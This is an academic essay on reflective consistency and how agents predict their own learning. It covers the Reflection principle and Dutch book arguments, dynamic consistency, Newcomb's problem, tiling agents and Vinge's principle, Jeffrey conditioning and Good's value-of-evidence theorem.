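# Reflective consistency and how an agent can predict the effects of its own learning

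## What it means for an agent to predict its own learning

An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining its own way of learning and deciding, it approves of keeping it. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program, so long as it holds beliefs, revises them and acts on them. To approve of its way of learning, the agent has to form beliefs about what that learning will lead it to believe. People often do this. For example, a patient who agrees to a medical test has usually thought about what she will believe and do if the result is positive. Such predictions are difficult because the agent does not yet have the information, or has not yet done the reasoning, that will settle what it comes to believe. Economists, philosophers of probability, logicians and researchers who study AI systems that could rewrite themselves have each worked on parts of this problem.

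A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A learning rule takes an agent from its present credences and a new piece of evidence to its next credences. Under the standard rule, conditioning, an agent that learns E replaces its credence in A with its earlier credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). A policy is a rule from observations to actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write it as a function π: O → A and count the agent's memory as part of what it observes. A single policy can then describe a whole learning agent, because it specifies what the agent would do given anything it might have seen and remembered.

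### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose an agent is about to flip a coin ten times. It does not know the coin's bias (the chance of heads on each flip). Before seeing any evidence, it treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior, so its estimate of the bias today is 1/2. If k of the ten flips land heads, conditioning will move the estimate to (k+1)/12. Seven heads, for example, would move it to 8/12, or 2/3. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (k+1)/(n+2) after k heads in n flips, as though the agent had seen one head and one tail before it began.

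The agent can also work out how likely each k is. For a coin of bias p, the chance of k heads is the number of ways to choose k flips out of ten, times p^k(1−p)^(10−k). Averaging this over a uniform prior gives 1/11 for every k from 0 to 10. The uniform prior puts as much weight on heavily biased coins as on nearly fair ones, so ten heads is as likely as five, even though a fair coin gives five far more often. The agent's future estimate is therefore equally likely to be 1/12, 2/12 and so on up to 11/12, and the mean of these is 66/132 = 1/2, which is today's estimate.

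The agent therefore knows the distribution of its future belief without knowing which belief it will hold. For instance, it knows that its estimate has a 2/11 chance of ending above 3/4. It can also predict its behaviour. If its policy is to bet on heads when its estimate is above 1/2, on tails when it is below 1/2, and not at all when it is exactly 1/2, then it will bet on heads with probability 5/11, on tails with probability 5/11, and not at all with probability 1/11. The match between the agent's current credence and its expected future credence is closely related to the Reflection principle, the norm that one's present credence in A, given that one's future credence in A will be r, should be r.

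Before the first flip, the agent can work out whether it would prefer to learn in some other way. Suppose it measures the error of an estimate by the squared distance from the true bias. If it ignored the flips and stayed at 1/2, it would expect an error of 1/12. The share of heads, k/10, has an expected error of 1/60. The agent's own rule, (k+1)/12, has an expected error of 1/72. By the agent's present credences, no other rule for using the same ten flips does better, so it approves of keeping the rule it has.

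### Where the easy case breaks down

The agent with the coin could list all eleven possible lessons in advance, but a chemist in 1890 could not have listed everything she might believe about the atom in 1920, because she had no hypothesis about an atomic nucleus. Conditioning only moves credence among hypotheses that already have some. She could reserve a little credence for "something I have not thought of", but that hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so she could not work out how much a given experiment should raise or lower it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the corresponding point about plans in *Embedded Agency*. An agent can decide beforehand what its later self should do in every situation only if it can foresee all the situations, and a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

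Sometimes an agent learns by computation alone, without new evidence. For example, the digit of pi at position 10^30 is far beyond any that anyone has computed, and a sensible credence that it is a 7 is 1/10. After a long enough calculation that credence would be 0 or 1, and the expected value of the later credence is again 1/10, as in the coin example. But each of the eleven results of the coin flips was possible, whereas nine of the ten candidate digits contradict the definition of pi, which the agent already knows. The usual theory cannot represent such ignorance because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner would already know the digit. They call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. It also arises outside mathematics. An agent could know the true laws of physics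 and the exact starting state of the universe and still be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. Starting from rough credences and conditioning on each theorem as one proves it doesn't help, since the credences then swing wildly instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

The coin agent also knew its own rule and could simulate it. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about generally cannot simulate itself fully, because a complete model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent. People cannot do so either, because they cannot inspect much of what motivates them. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives an example, though for a different purpose, in which each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas. One soda produces a strong but wholly subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla, and subjects can discover their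 changed taste only by seeing which ice cream they pick. A subject can predict his choice from the statistics of earlier subjects, as an outside observer would, but he cannot derive it from his own motives.

Finally, an agent's prediction about itself can change the outcome, unlike its prediction about a coin toss. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who must map the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. Any map she draws will therefore be false. A person's predictions about herself can fail in the same way. Suppose a woman will go to the gym tomorrow exactly when she is less than half sure today that she will go, because doubt motivates her and confidence makes her lazy. If her credence is 0.3 she will go, and if it is 0.8 she won't, so no credence she could hold matches the outcome it produces. Logicians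 have used self-defeating cases like these to prove that complete self-prediction is impossible.

### Consistency over time, and on reflection

An agent that can forecast its own later choices may still dislike what it foresees. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) concluded that a person who chooses the best plan for spending his resources over the coming years will generally not keep to it when free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as he expected. An agent whose later choices match its earlier plans is dynamically consistent.

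The way people discount the future can lead them to abandon their plans. Suppose someone values a sum of money at its amount divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. Offered $100 in 52 weeks or $150 in 53, she values the first at about 1.9 and the second at about 2.8, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. Fifty-one weeks later, the offers are one and two weeks away, their values are 100 and 75, and she takes the $100, though she has learned nothing in the meantime. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, mentions it as an explanation of why people repeatedly press the snooze button. Strotz proved that, when the discount depends on the distance from the present, plans survive reconsideration only if the discount factor has the form k^t, which means that the person discounts all future dates at one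 constant rate. In his example, a person who discounts this way divides his spending between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether he decides in 1956 or in 1957.

In Strotz's account, a person who doesn't foresee that he will abandon his present plan becomes a spendthrift. If he does foresee it, he can bind his later self in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, or choose the best of the plans that his later self will carry out.

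A dynamically consistent agent can change its beliefs, as long as it still acts according to its earlier plan. The coin agent may assign heads a probability of 1/2 today and 11/12 tomorrow, after seeing ten heads. Its plan today already includes betting on heads in that case, and tomorrow it follows the plan.

Yudkowsky extended the idea from single choices to decision algorithms, calling an algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes she had a different one. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since she wishes that her future algorithm would decide otherwise, but some reflectively inconsistent agents are dynamically consistent. His main example is Newcomb's Problem. A reliable predictor sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, which it has filled with $1,000,000 only if it predicted that the agent would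 leave the $1,000 behind. Under causal decision theory, the view that one should pick the act with the best physical effects, the agent should take both boxes because their contents can no longer change. But if she considers the problem before the predictor has acted, the same theory recommends rewriting herself to take only the opaque box, because the rewrite causes the predictor to fill it. She calculates that she will get $1,000,000 if she rewrites herself and $1,000 if she doesn't.

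Whether this counts against the theory is disputed. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper held that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will simply make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky grants that some dilemmas are unfair in that way. If a superintelligence threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order instead of weighing the consequences, she would be right to rewrite herself, but this wouldn't show that weighing consequences is a bad way to decide. He thinks Newcomb's Problem is different because the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, however she arrives at it. The distinction seems sound, so anyone who charges a theory with reflective inconsistency has to describe the dilemma that produces it. Yudkowsky also concedes that he knows of no general method for calculating the relative worth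 of decision algorithms to an agent, so the charge can be made precise only for particular problems.

An agent can approve of its own way of thinking and also approve of quite different ones. The standard example is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the satisficer expects a successor built on its own pattern to achieve 110, it will approve of that successor, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also expect 150 from a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Since that also meets the threshold, the satisficer may just as readily build the maximiser. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, uses "reflectively stable" for an agent that will build only successors that think as it does in the respect at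 issue. The satisficer is therefore consistent but not stable. A stable agent need not have good values. For example, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable with respect to that goal, since a successor with any other goal would make fewer of them.

The difference matters for self-prediction because a satisficer that knows it approves of itself still cannot infer that it will be a satisficer next year. Researchers call the stronger kind of persistence tiling, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a floor. The term goes back to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. Demski and colleagues trace this work to the earlier ideas of dynamic and reflective consistency. They split an agent into successive moments and say that one moment trusts another if,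 given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A property tiles when earlier moments trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove that property.

### Vinge's principle

Vinge's principle is that an agent must often approve a more capable successor without being able to predict its exact actions. This makes it harder for an agent to trust its later self, because it cannot check everything that self will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers did not play at that level, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. They ran it anyway because they understood how it searched through possible continuations and could see that its search was aimed at winning.

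The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him as saying that he never wrote the sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. He had once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor any other writer could write such a story.

An observer can be confident that a chess program will win without knowing which moves it will make. Suppose that at every turn she assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought improbable, it suggests a strong idea that she missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So her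 beliefs about a capable agent include more than her forecasts of its individual actions.

The principle does not apply to a simple game where the best play is already common knowledge, because a stronger mind cannot surprise anyone there. A reader also objected in a comment on the Arbital page that a person could in theory predict every move Deep Blue makes by doing its calculations by hand. That is right, but it would take an absurd amount of time, so the principle still holds for agents that have to decide before they could finish the calculation.

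The principle also applies to an agent's own future self whenever that self will have thought for longer. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky describes a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. She wouldn't spend it if she expected to use it trying to lose, but she can't predict what she will think. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of a driver who plans her route through a new city and leaves the details to her later self.

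Standard decision theory handles this badly. If a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows, she cannot believe that her later self will act rationally without already knowing which policy it will follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, therefore lists expected utility maximisation among the frameworks that fail to reflect the principle. The coin agent also fails to reflect it, because it could fill in its whole table of responses before the first flip. Its later self has more information but doesn't reason any better.

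An agent can instead reason about its later self in general terms. In work on tiling agents, claims about a successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers. The agent may rely on "whatever my successor does, it will first have shown to be safe", but not on "my successor will do this". Fallenstein and Soares reviewed attempts to support such general claims with formal proofs. The main obstacle to these attempts is Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs.

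## Coherence arguments about expected future belief

An agent that cannot foresee what it will believe can still ask how its present credences should relate to its later ones. The best-known answer is the Reflection principle, which the statistician Michael Goldstein defended in 1983 and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended in his 1984 paper *Belief and the Will*. The coin agent obeys it automatically. Van Fraassen held that every rational agent must obey it, because a bookmaker could otherwise guarantee a profit at the agent's expense. Most philosophers reject the principle as a general rule, since people sometimes have good reason to distrust what they will later believe. If these philosophers are right, the betting argument leads to a false conclusion. That would also be a problem for conditioning, because a nearly identical argument is one of its main supports.

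### Two forms of the principle

Let P stand for an agent's present credences and P′ for its credences at some later time. The Reflection principle is

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

for every r that the agent thinks it might come to hold. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes someone who obeys this rule as treating her future self as an expert. If she is certain that she will give A a credence of 0.9, she gives it 0.9 already.

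Usually she will be unsure what she is going to believe, and for that case a second form follows from the first. Suppose her later credence could take any of the values r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. Exactly one of these will turn out to be the true value, so the probability calculus makes her present credence in A a weighted average:

P(A) = Σ P(A | P′(A) = rᵢ) × P(P′(A) = rᵢ).

By the Reflection principle the first factor in each term is just rᵢ, which leaves

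P(A) = Σ rᵢ × P(P′(A) = rᵢ).

The right-hand side is the agent's expected later credence, so if she obeys the conditional form, her present credence also equals the mean of the credences she might later hold.

The expectation form does not imply the conditional form. Suppose a woman thinks that tomorrow morning is equally likely to be cloudy or clear. Her credence in afternoon rain is 0.6 given a cloudy morning and 0.4 given a clear one, so tonight her credence in rain is 0.5. She also knows that she will overreact to the sky, raising her credence to 0.8 if she sees clouds and lowering it to 0.2 if she doesn't. Her expected credence tomorrow is the mean of 0.8 and 0.2, which equals her credence tonight, as the expectation form requires. But given that her credence will be 0.8, she now thinks rain is only 0.6 likely, which violates the conditional form.

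### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used such bets to argue that credences should obey the axioms of probability. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain regards 0.6 as a fair price for buying or selling a bet that pays 1 if it rains. If the bet is void unless some condition holds, the fair price is her credence in rain given that condition.

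Let Q be the claim "my credence in rain tomorrow will be 0.8". The woman's credence in Q is 0.5, and her credence in rain given Q is 0.6. Tonight a bookie pays her 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and is void unless Q is true. He also sells her, for 0.05, a side bet that pays 0.1 if Q is true. Tomorrow morning, if her credence in rain has become 0.8, he offers to sell her a bet on rain for 0.8, which she then considers a fair price.

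| Her gain or loss | Q true, rain | Q true, no rain | Q false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the conditional bet for 0.6 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Buys the side bet for 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Buys a bet on rain for 0.8 if Q is true | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

If Q is true, she has bought back for 0.8 the bet she sold for 0.6. The side bet moves some of the loss to the case where Q is false. Doubling the side bet would make her loss exactly 0.1 whether or not Q is true. More generally, if her credence in Q is d and her credence in A given Q is n, the bookie can fix her loss at d(r − n) whatever happens. When r is smaller than n, he takes the other side of every bet.

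David Lewis had already devised the same kind of Dutch book against people who do not update by conditioning, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Lewis's version replaces Q with "the morning is cloudy". The woman's credence in rain given clouds is 0.6, but she will move to 0.8 when she sees clouds, so the bookie can offer the same three bets and win the same amounts.

Some philosophers think that neither book shows anything. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that a sensible agent would foresee the third bet and refuse the first two, although Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's 1993 reply compelling. David Christensen made a more basic objection in 1991. He accepted that a person's beliefs at one moment should fit together, but he saw no more wrong with a conflict between her beliefs on Monday and Tuesday than with a disagreement between two people. Briggs replies that nobody can plan or draw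 inferences over time unless her earlier and later selves cohere better than two strangers would. This seems right about the policies by which a person revises her beliefs, since she chooses or endorses those now, but it is less clear that it applies to changes that merely happen to her.

### Later beliefs that deserve no trust

Christensen's best-known example is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone is certain that she will have taken it by tomorrow. According to the Reflection principle, she should already be 99% confident that she can fly. But the fact that a drug will cause a belief is no evidence that the belief is true. If she doesn't follow the principle, a bookie could profit by buying a bet from her today that pays 1 if she can fly, for almost nothing, and selling it back to her tomorrow for 0.99. Following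 the principle would prevent this loss, but she would then hold the delusion a day before the drug caused it.

William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will eventually forget this particular meal. You will then remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. The Reflection principle requires you to hold that credence now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

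In a case from Frank Arntzenius, a traveller might end up doubting a perfectly good memory. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take her to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. She finds herself on the mountain path. She knows that when she arrives she will remember the mountains, that she would remember them in either case, and that she will therefore give the mountain route a credence of only 1/2. Tonight she should be certain of it. Nothing will have gone wrong with her memory, and her doubt on arrival will be quite reasonable. (Wolfgang Spohn has since studied what agents who expect to forget should believe.)

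As Briggs notes, these people break the rule if they think the mishap might happen, even if it never does, and it would often be foolish of them to rule it out.

Van Fraassen's defence of the principle drew on a wider view of what it is to state a credence, which Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on Reflection*, call voluntarism and contrast with descriptivism. Descriptivists hold that a person who says rain is 60% likely is reporting a fact about her own mind, whereas voluntarists hold that she is making a commitment. If voluntarism is right, the woman who overreacts to clouds is in an odd position, because she expects to commit herself to 0.8 tomorrow but already declines to stand behind it tonight. This argument has some force when the later opinion will be her own considered judgement. It has much less in the case of LSQ, because someone who will believe something only because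 of a chemical has not committed herself to anything and can disown the belief in advance without bad faith.

Van Fraassen (1995) returned to such cases, which he compared to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would impair his judgement. He argued, this time without relying on Dutch books, that anyone who conditions must also satisfy the Reflection principle. In 2007, Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that this argument works only if the agent is certain that she will condition and that she will then know her own credences, but someone who always conditions could still suspect that she won't in future.

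### When the principle does hold

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock suggested that the principle describes an idealised reasoner rather than binding everyone. As Briggs tells it, their "Rational Joe" makes mistakes in weighing evidence but corrects those he notices. He expects to overrate his evidence as much as to underrate it, so he trusts his later credences on average. Briggs objects that this doesn't explain whether, or where, the Dutch book argument fails for people less reliable than Joe.

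If Joe's errors cancel only on average, he is sure to satisfy the expectation form but may violate the conditional form. The woman watching the sky overrates the chance of rain by 0.2 when it is cloudy and underrates it by 0.2 when it is clear. Her errors cancel, but the bookie still takes her money. To satisfy the conditional form, which is the principle itself, Joe must expect his errors to cancel at each value his later credence might take.

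Briggs's own proposal, Qualified Reflection, states the conditions under which the rule can be proved. It assumes that the agent knows her present credences, that she is sure conditioning is the right way to update, and that everything she might learn can be set out as a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true. (The last of these fails for the chemist of 1890, who could not have listed what she would learn about the atom.) Given these assumptions, the agent must obey the Reflection principle if she is certain of two things:

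- whatever she learns, her later credence in A will be her present credence in A given that evidence;
- whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true.

The proof doesn't rely on betting, and the coin agent can illustrate it. Let A be the claim that an eleventh flip will land heads. The agent's credence in A will be 2/3 after the first ten flips if and only if exactly seven of them land heads, which can happen in 120 different orders. Given any one of those orders, its present credence in A is 2/3. So its present credence in A, given that its later credence will be 2/3, is an average of 120 numbers that all equal 2/3, which is also 2/3. The same reasoning applies to every other value its credence might reach.

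Luc Bovens offered an apparent counterexample to the Reflection principle. He imagined a scientist who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but who knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Under Reflection, she should lower her credence now. Bovens thought this was wrong because expecting evidence against a hypothesis is not the same as having it. Briggs thinks she should lower it, provided she expects to respond correctly to true evidence that is not misleading. This seems right, because if sound reasoning from true premises will probably lead her to reject the hypothesis, the fate of her colleagues' discoveries is already evidence against it. More generally, an agent who fully trusts her later credence cannot expect it to be higher or lower than her current one.

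Briggs gives an example that is harder to classify. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where every professor holds that belief is partly a matter of choice, and she expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks studying there could impair her judgement, she should ignore the prediction. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, then under Qualified Reflection her probability that God exists, conditional on her becoming 90% confident of it, should be 0.9. Briggs admits that the account does not cover a student whose education would give her good reason to doubt conditioning itself, because the proof assumes that she is sure of it.

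### How far to depart from it

Few people are certain that they will always update properly on true evidence, so Briggs adds a formula, called Distorted Reflection, for everyone else:

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r − D(r).

D(r) is how much the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. To calculate it, she takes the difference r − P(A | W) for each combination W of a piece of evidence with the later credence r. She then averages these differences, weighting each by the probability of W given that her credence will be r. For the woman who sees clouds and moves to 0.8, the only such combination is a cloudy morning with a credence of 0.8, so D(0.8) = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

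In a more complicated example from Maher, your friend Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. You are 90% confident that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, then by your present credences there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he has guessed wrongly. So D(1) is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will be certain of it, should be 0.95. Suppose instead that Persi speaks faster when he is guessing, so that you could in principle tell the difference but won't. In a tenth of the cases where he reports heads, your certainty will be too high by 0.5, and in the rest it will be exactly right, so the average error is again 0.05.

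The formula also shows when a belief still carries some information even though a drug might have caused it. Suppose you could justifiably be 99% confident that you can fly only if you heard the voice of God announce it from the clouds. You give this a chance of 1 in 1,000, and on any other evidence your credence in flying should be 0.001. Suppose also that LSQ works by making you believe that you have heard the voice. If you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that you will take the drug, then the voice and the drug are about equally likely explanations for your being 99% confident. Your credence now in flying, given that you will be that confident, should therefore be about 0.5. If you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that you will take the drug, it should be about 0.01.

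Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus alone, so no coherent agent can violate it. For the same reason, an agent cannot use it to work out how much to distrust herself. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also expresses a hard-to-estimate quantity in terms of easier ones. An agent who has badly misjudged her tendency to overreact will get the wrong answer from the formula because her inputs are wrong.

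### Incoherence and self-doubt

If people may break the Reflection principle without fault, we need to explain why the bookie can profit from them. Briggs's explanation starts by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt, which is suspecting that one is incoherent. A man who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. A man who believes *that he holds* both of those beliefs has self-doubt. He must be wrong about either his own mind or the rain, but what he believes about himself could easily be true.

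Briggs sorts Dutch books into these two kinds by adapting a remark by the philosopher G. E. Moore about the difference between supposing that something is true and supposing that one thinks so. Briggs takes the bets that the agent's actual credences lead her to accept and works out what they would pay in every possible situation, including those in which her credences would have been different and she would have refused the bets. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose money in every situation, and merely self-doubting if they lose only where she has the credences that make her accept them.

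Consider two women who both give Q a credence of 0.5 and rain a credence of 0.6 given Q. The first will move to 0.8 on seeing clouds. Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that she cannot mistake her evidence, so if she sees clouds, only cloudy situations count, and she loses 0.15 on her three bets in all of them. If the morning is clear, she makes only the first two bets and loses 0.05 in every clear situation. She is incoherent because she loses in every situation that counts, whether she sees clouds or a clear sky. The second woman fears that she will overreact to clouds, but she will actually move to 0.6 on seeing them, as conditioning requires. Q is therefore false, so she makes only the first two bets and loses 0.05. But those bets would have paid 0.65 if Q had been true and the afternoon dry, so she is not incoherent by Briggs's test. This is what common sense suggests, since she has only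 doubted herself.

Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, replied that the test is too strict a standard for coherence. Suppose the second woman will also know for certain, tomorrow morning, what her credence in rain is. Her evidence will then include whether Q is true, and the test counts only situations in which her evidence is true. This excludes the situation where she would have won 0.65. She loses in all the others, so the test now classes her as incoherent. Yet her doubts about herself are as reasonable as before, and the only change is that she will know her own mind better. This objection seems decisive against the test, but it does not affect Qualified Reflection, whose proof does not depend on the test.

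Mahtani later proposed a different criterion in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014). Just as a logical contradiction is false however one interprets its non-logical words, a genuine Dutch book must lose the agent money however one interprets the non-logical words in the bets. The book against the second woman fails this condition because "my credence will be 0.8" could have meant something else, and then the bookie's third bet would not have matched the first. Mahtani's proposal does not settle whether Lewis's argument for conditioning meets the condition.

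### What the bookie has to know

Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, accepts Mahtani's conclusion about the Reflection principle but rejects this argument for it. People bet on what a sentence says, and a bet on a different claim that the same words might have expressed is a different bet. He thinks the flaw in the Dutch book argument is that the bookie's plan requires him to find out tomorrow whether the woman's credence in rain is 0.8. Her loss is certain only if he cannot be wrong about her credence. If it is 0.8 and he fails to notice, he won't offer the third bet. If the afternoon then stays dry, she keeps the 0.6 and gains 0.05 on the side bet, which leaves her 0.65 better off.

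A defender could answer that the woman surely knows her own credences, so it is fair for the bookie to know them too. Rescorla denies that she must know them. He describes a defence attorney who is confident that his client is guilty but has persuaded himself that he has no such confidence. Hardly anyone could tell by introspection whether their credence was exactly 0.8 or differed from it in the fourteenth decimal place.

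Lewis's argument also assumes that no one mistakes the evidence, but Rescorla shows that it can work without this assumption. He considers cases in which the agent and the bookie become certain of the same thing, which may be false. Tomorrow morning the bookie offers a bet on rain for 0.8 that is void unless the morning is cloudy, and he offers it however the sky looks to them. If the woman is certain that it is cloudy, her credence in rain is 0.8 and she finds the price fair. If she is certain that it is clear, she expects the bet to be void and has no reason to refuse. So she loses 0.15 if the morning really is cloudy and 0.05 if it is clear, even when both of them have misread the sky.

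No one can repair the argument for the Reflection principle in this way. Rescorla extends a theorem of Skyrms's to show that, in these cases, no set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent who obeys the probability axioms and conditions on whatever she becomes certain of, even if she violates the Reflection principle. Suppose the woman becomes certain of Q itself. Conditioning on Q takes her credence in rain to 0.6, so she turns down the bet at 0.8, even though she is now certain that her credence is 0.8. She could not make this mistake if evidence were always true. Anyone who learned Q would then really have a credence of 0.8, and since conditioning would give her a credence of P(rain | Q), P(rain | Q) would have to equal 0.8, as the Reflection principle requires.

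An agent who violates the principle but will in fact know her own credences perfectly still loses whatever happens. Rescorla answers that a loss counts as sure only if it is certain from her own point of view. He compares her to someone who gives a credence of 0.2 to the claim that Hesperus is Phosphorus, not realising that both are names for Venus. If that person bets against the claim at those odds, she cannot possibly win, but she has not been irrational, because for all she knew she could have won.

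This leaves an agent who has perfect access to her own credences and is certain that she makes no errors about them. Rescorla grants a strong case that a bookie could exploit her if she violated the principle. He finds this harmless because no such agent exists, and he doubts that a principle restricted to such agents would face serious counterexamples. That doubt seems misplaced, because a drug could distort her beliefs about flying and leave her introspection intact. She would know that she was going to be 99% confident of flying, but she would have no reason to believe it today, and the bookie would still profit. The bets would reveal a misfortune that she can foresee but cannot prevent. Any fault lies in the change that the drug will cause, which violates conditioning.

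The drug case therefore supports Briggs's view that violating the principle amounts to suspecting that one will fail to condition on true evidence, even though the test built on that view fails. It also explains why the argument for conditioning is stronger. Someone who adopts a policy of moving to 0.8 if she sees clouds, when she thinks clouds support only 0.6, could adopt a better policy tonight. Rescorla takes no position on whether the argument for conditioning ultimately succeeds.

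### The mean of future belief, its spread and its accuracy

If an agent trusts her later self in the way Qualified Reflection requires, the principle fixes the mean of the credences she might come to hold, but not their spread. Suppose three women each have a credence of 0.5 tonight that it will rain tomorrow afternoon. The first will learn nothing before then, so her credence will stay at 0.5. The second will look at the sky and move to 0.8 or 0.2, which she thinks the sky will warrant. The third will hear from an infallible source and move to 1 or 0. All three obey the principle, but none can use it to work out how much she will learn.

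The spread does affect how accurate each of them expects to become. One can measure the error of a credence in rain by its squared distance from 1 if it rains and from 0 if it doesn't. At 0.5 the error is 0.25 either way. The second woman expects her error to fall to 0.16 after looking at the sky, and the third expects hers to fall to 0. The woman who overreacts moves as far as the second, but by her present credences her expected error would rise from 0.25 to 0.28, so she would do better not to look. Among agents who obey the principle and start from the same credence, those who expect their beliefs to move further also expect to end up closer to the truth. Economists have used this link to test whether people's beliefs move too much.

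All these figures come from the women's own credences, which could be badly wrong. Suppose the second woman lives in a valley where only three cloudy mornings in ten lead to rain. She will be far too confident of rain whenever she sees clouds. She may also be wrong about how often the morning is cloudy, and so about how often she will be that confident. But as long as she doesn't suspect either error, her credences tonight satisfy the Reflection principle, and the bookie cannot make a Dutch book against her.

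## Coherence when the possible lessons or one's own beliefs are unknown

Briggs's proof of the Reflection principle assumes that the agent can list everything she might learn and that she knows her own credences. Often neither assumption holds, and people sometimes come to use concepts they don't yet have. Even then, an agent can ask whether she would want her later credences to guide her decisions, which leads to weaker conditions for trusting them.

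### Learning that the agent cannot put into words

Suppose a man glances at a chair in a dim room. His credence that it is green rather than blue was 0.3 before he looked, and now it is 0.7. He can't condition on what he saw, because he has no sentence that captures it and he hasn't become certain of either colour. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The man takes his new credences in the two colours as given, keeps his old credences conditional on each colour, and works out the rest:

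P′(A) = P(A | green) × P′(green) + P(A | blue) × P′(blue).

If he thinks the chair is 90% likely to be his grandmother's if it is green and 20% likely if it is blue, his credence that it is hers rises from 41% to 69%.

Someone thinking about a hard subject may expect an insight without knowing what it will be about. Brian Skyrms calls this black-box learning. A model of it contains only a person's initial credences and those she might end up with. But the drug LSQ, which makes people confident that they can fly, also changes credences by a hidden process, so the model needs a way to distinguish learning from other changes in credence. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses a theorem about decisions to draw this distinction.

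### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this idea in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Suppose a woman is planning tomorrow's lunch, and her credence in rain is 0.5. A picnic is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while lunch indoors is worth 7 either way. If she decides tonight, she will eat indoors, since she expects only 5 from the picnic. But she could wait and look at the morning sky, which she thinks is equally likely to be clear or cloudy. She puts the chance of rain at 0.2 if it is clear and 0.8 if it is cloudy. On a clear morning she would choose the picnic and expect 8, and on a cloudy one she would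 stay indoors and get 7, so she expects 7.5 if she waits.

For the general proof, let K₁, K₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, and let U(A, K) be the utility of act A in state K. For each act A and each possible result e of the observation, define

g(A, e) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ and e) × U(A, Kᵢ).

The quantity g(A, e) is the part of act A's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is e. An agent who decides now must pick one act for all results. If A* is her best choice, its expected utility is the sum of g(A*, e) over all results. If she waits and conditions on the result, she can pick whichever act has the highest g(A, e) for the e she observes. That maximum is at least g(A*, e) for every e, so its sum over all results is at least as large as the sum for A*. The two sums are equal only if A* would still be among the best acts after every result.

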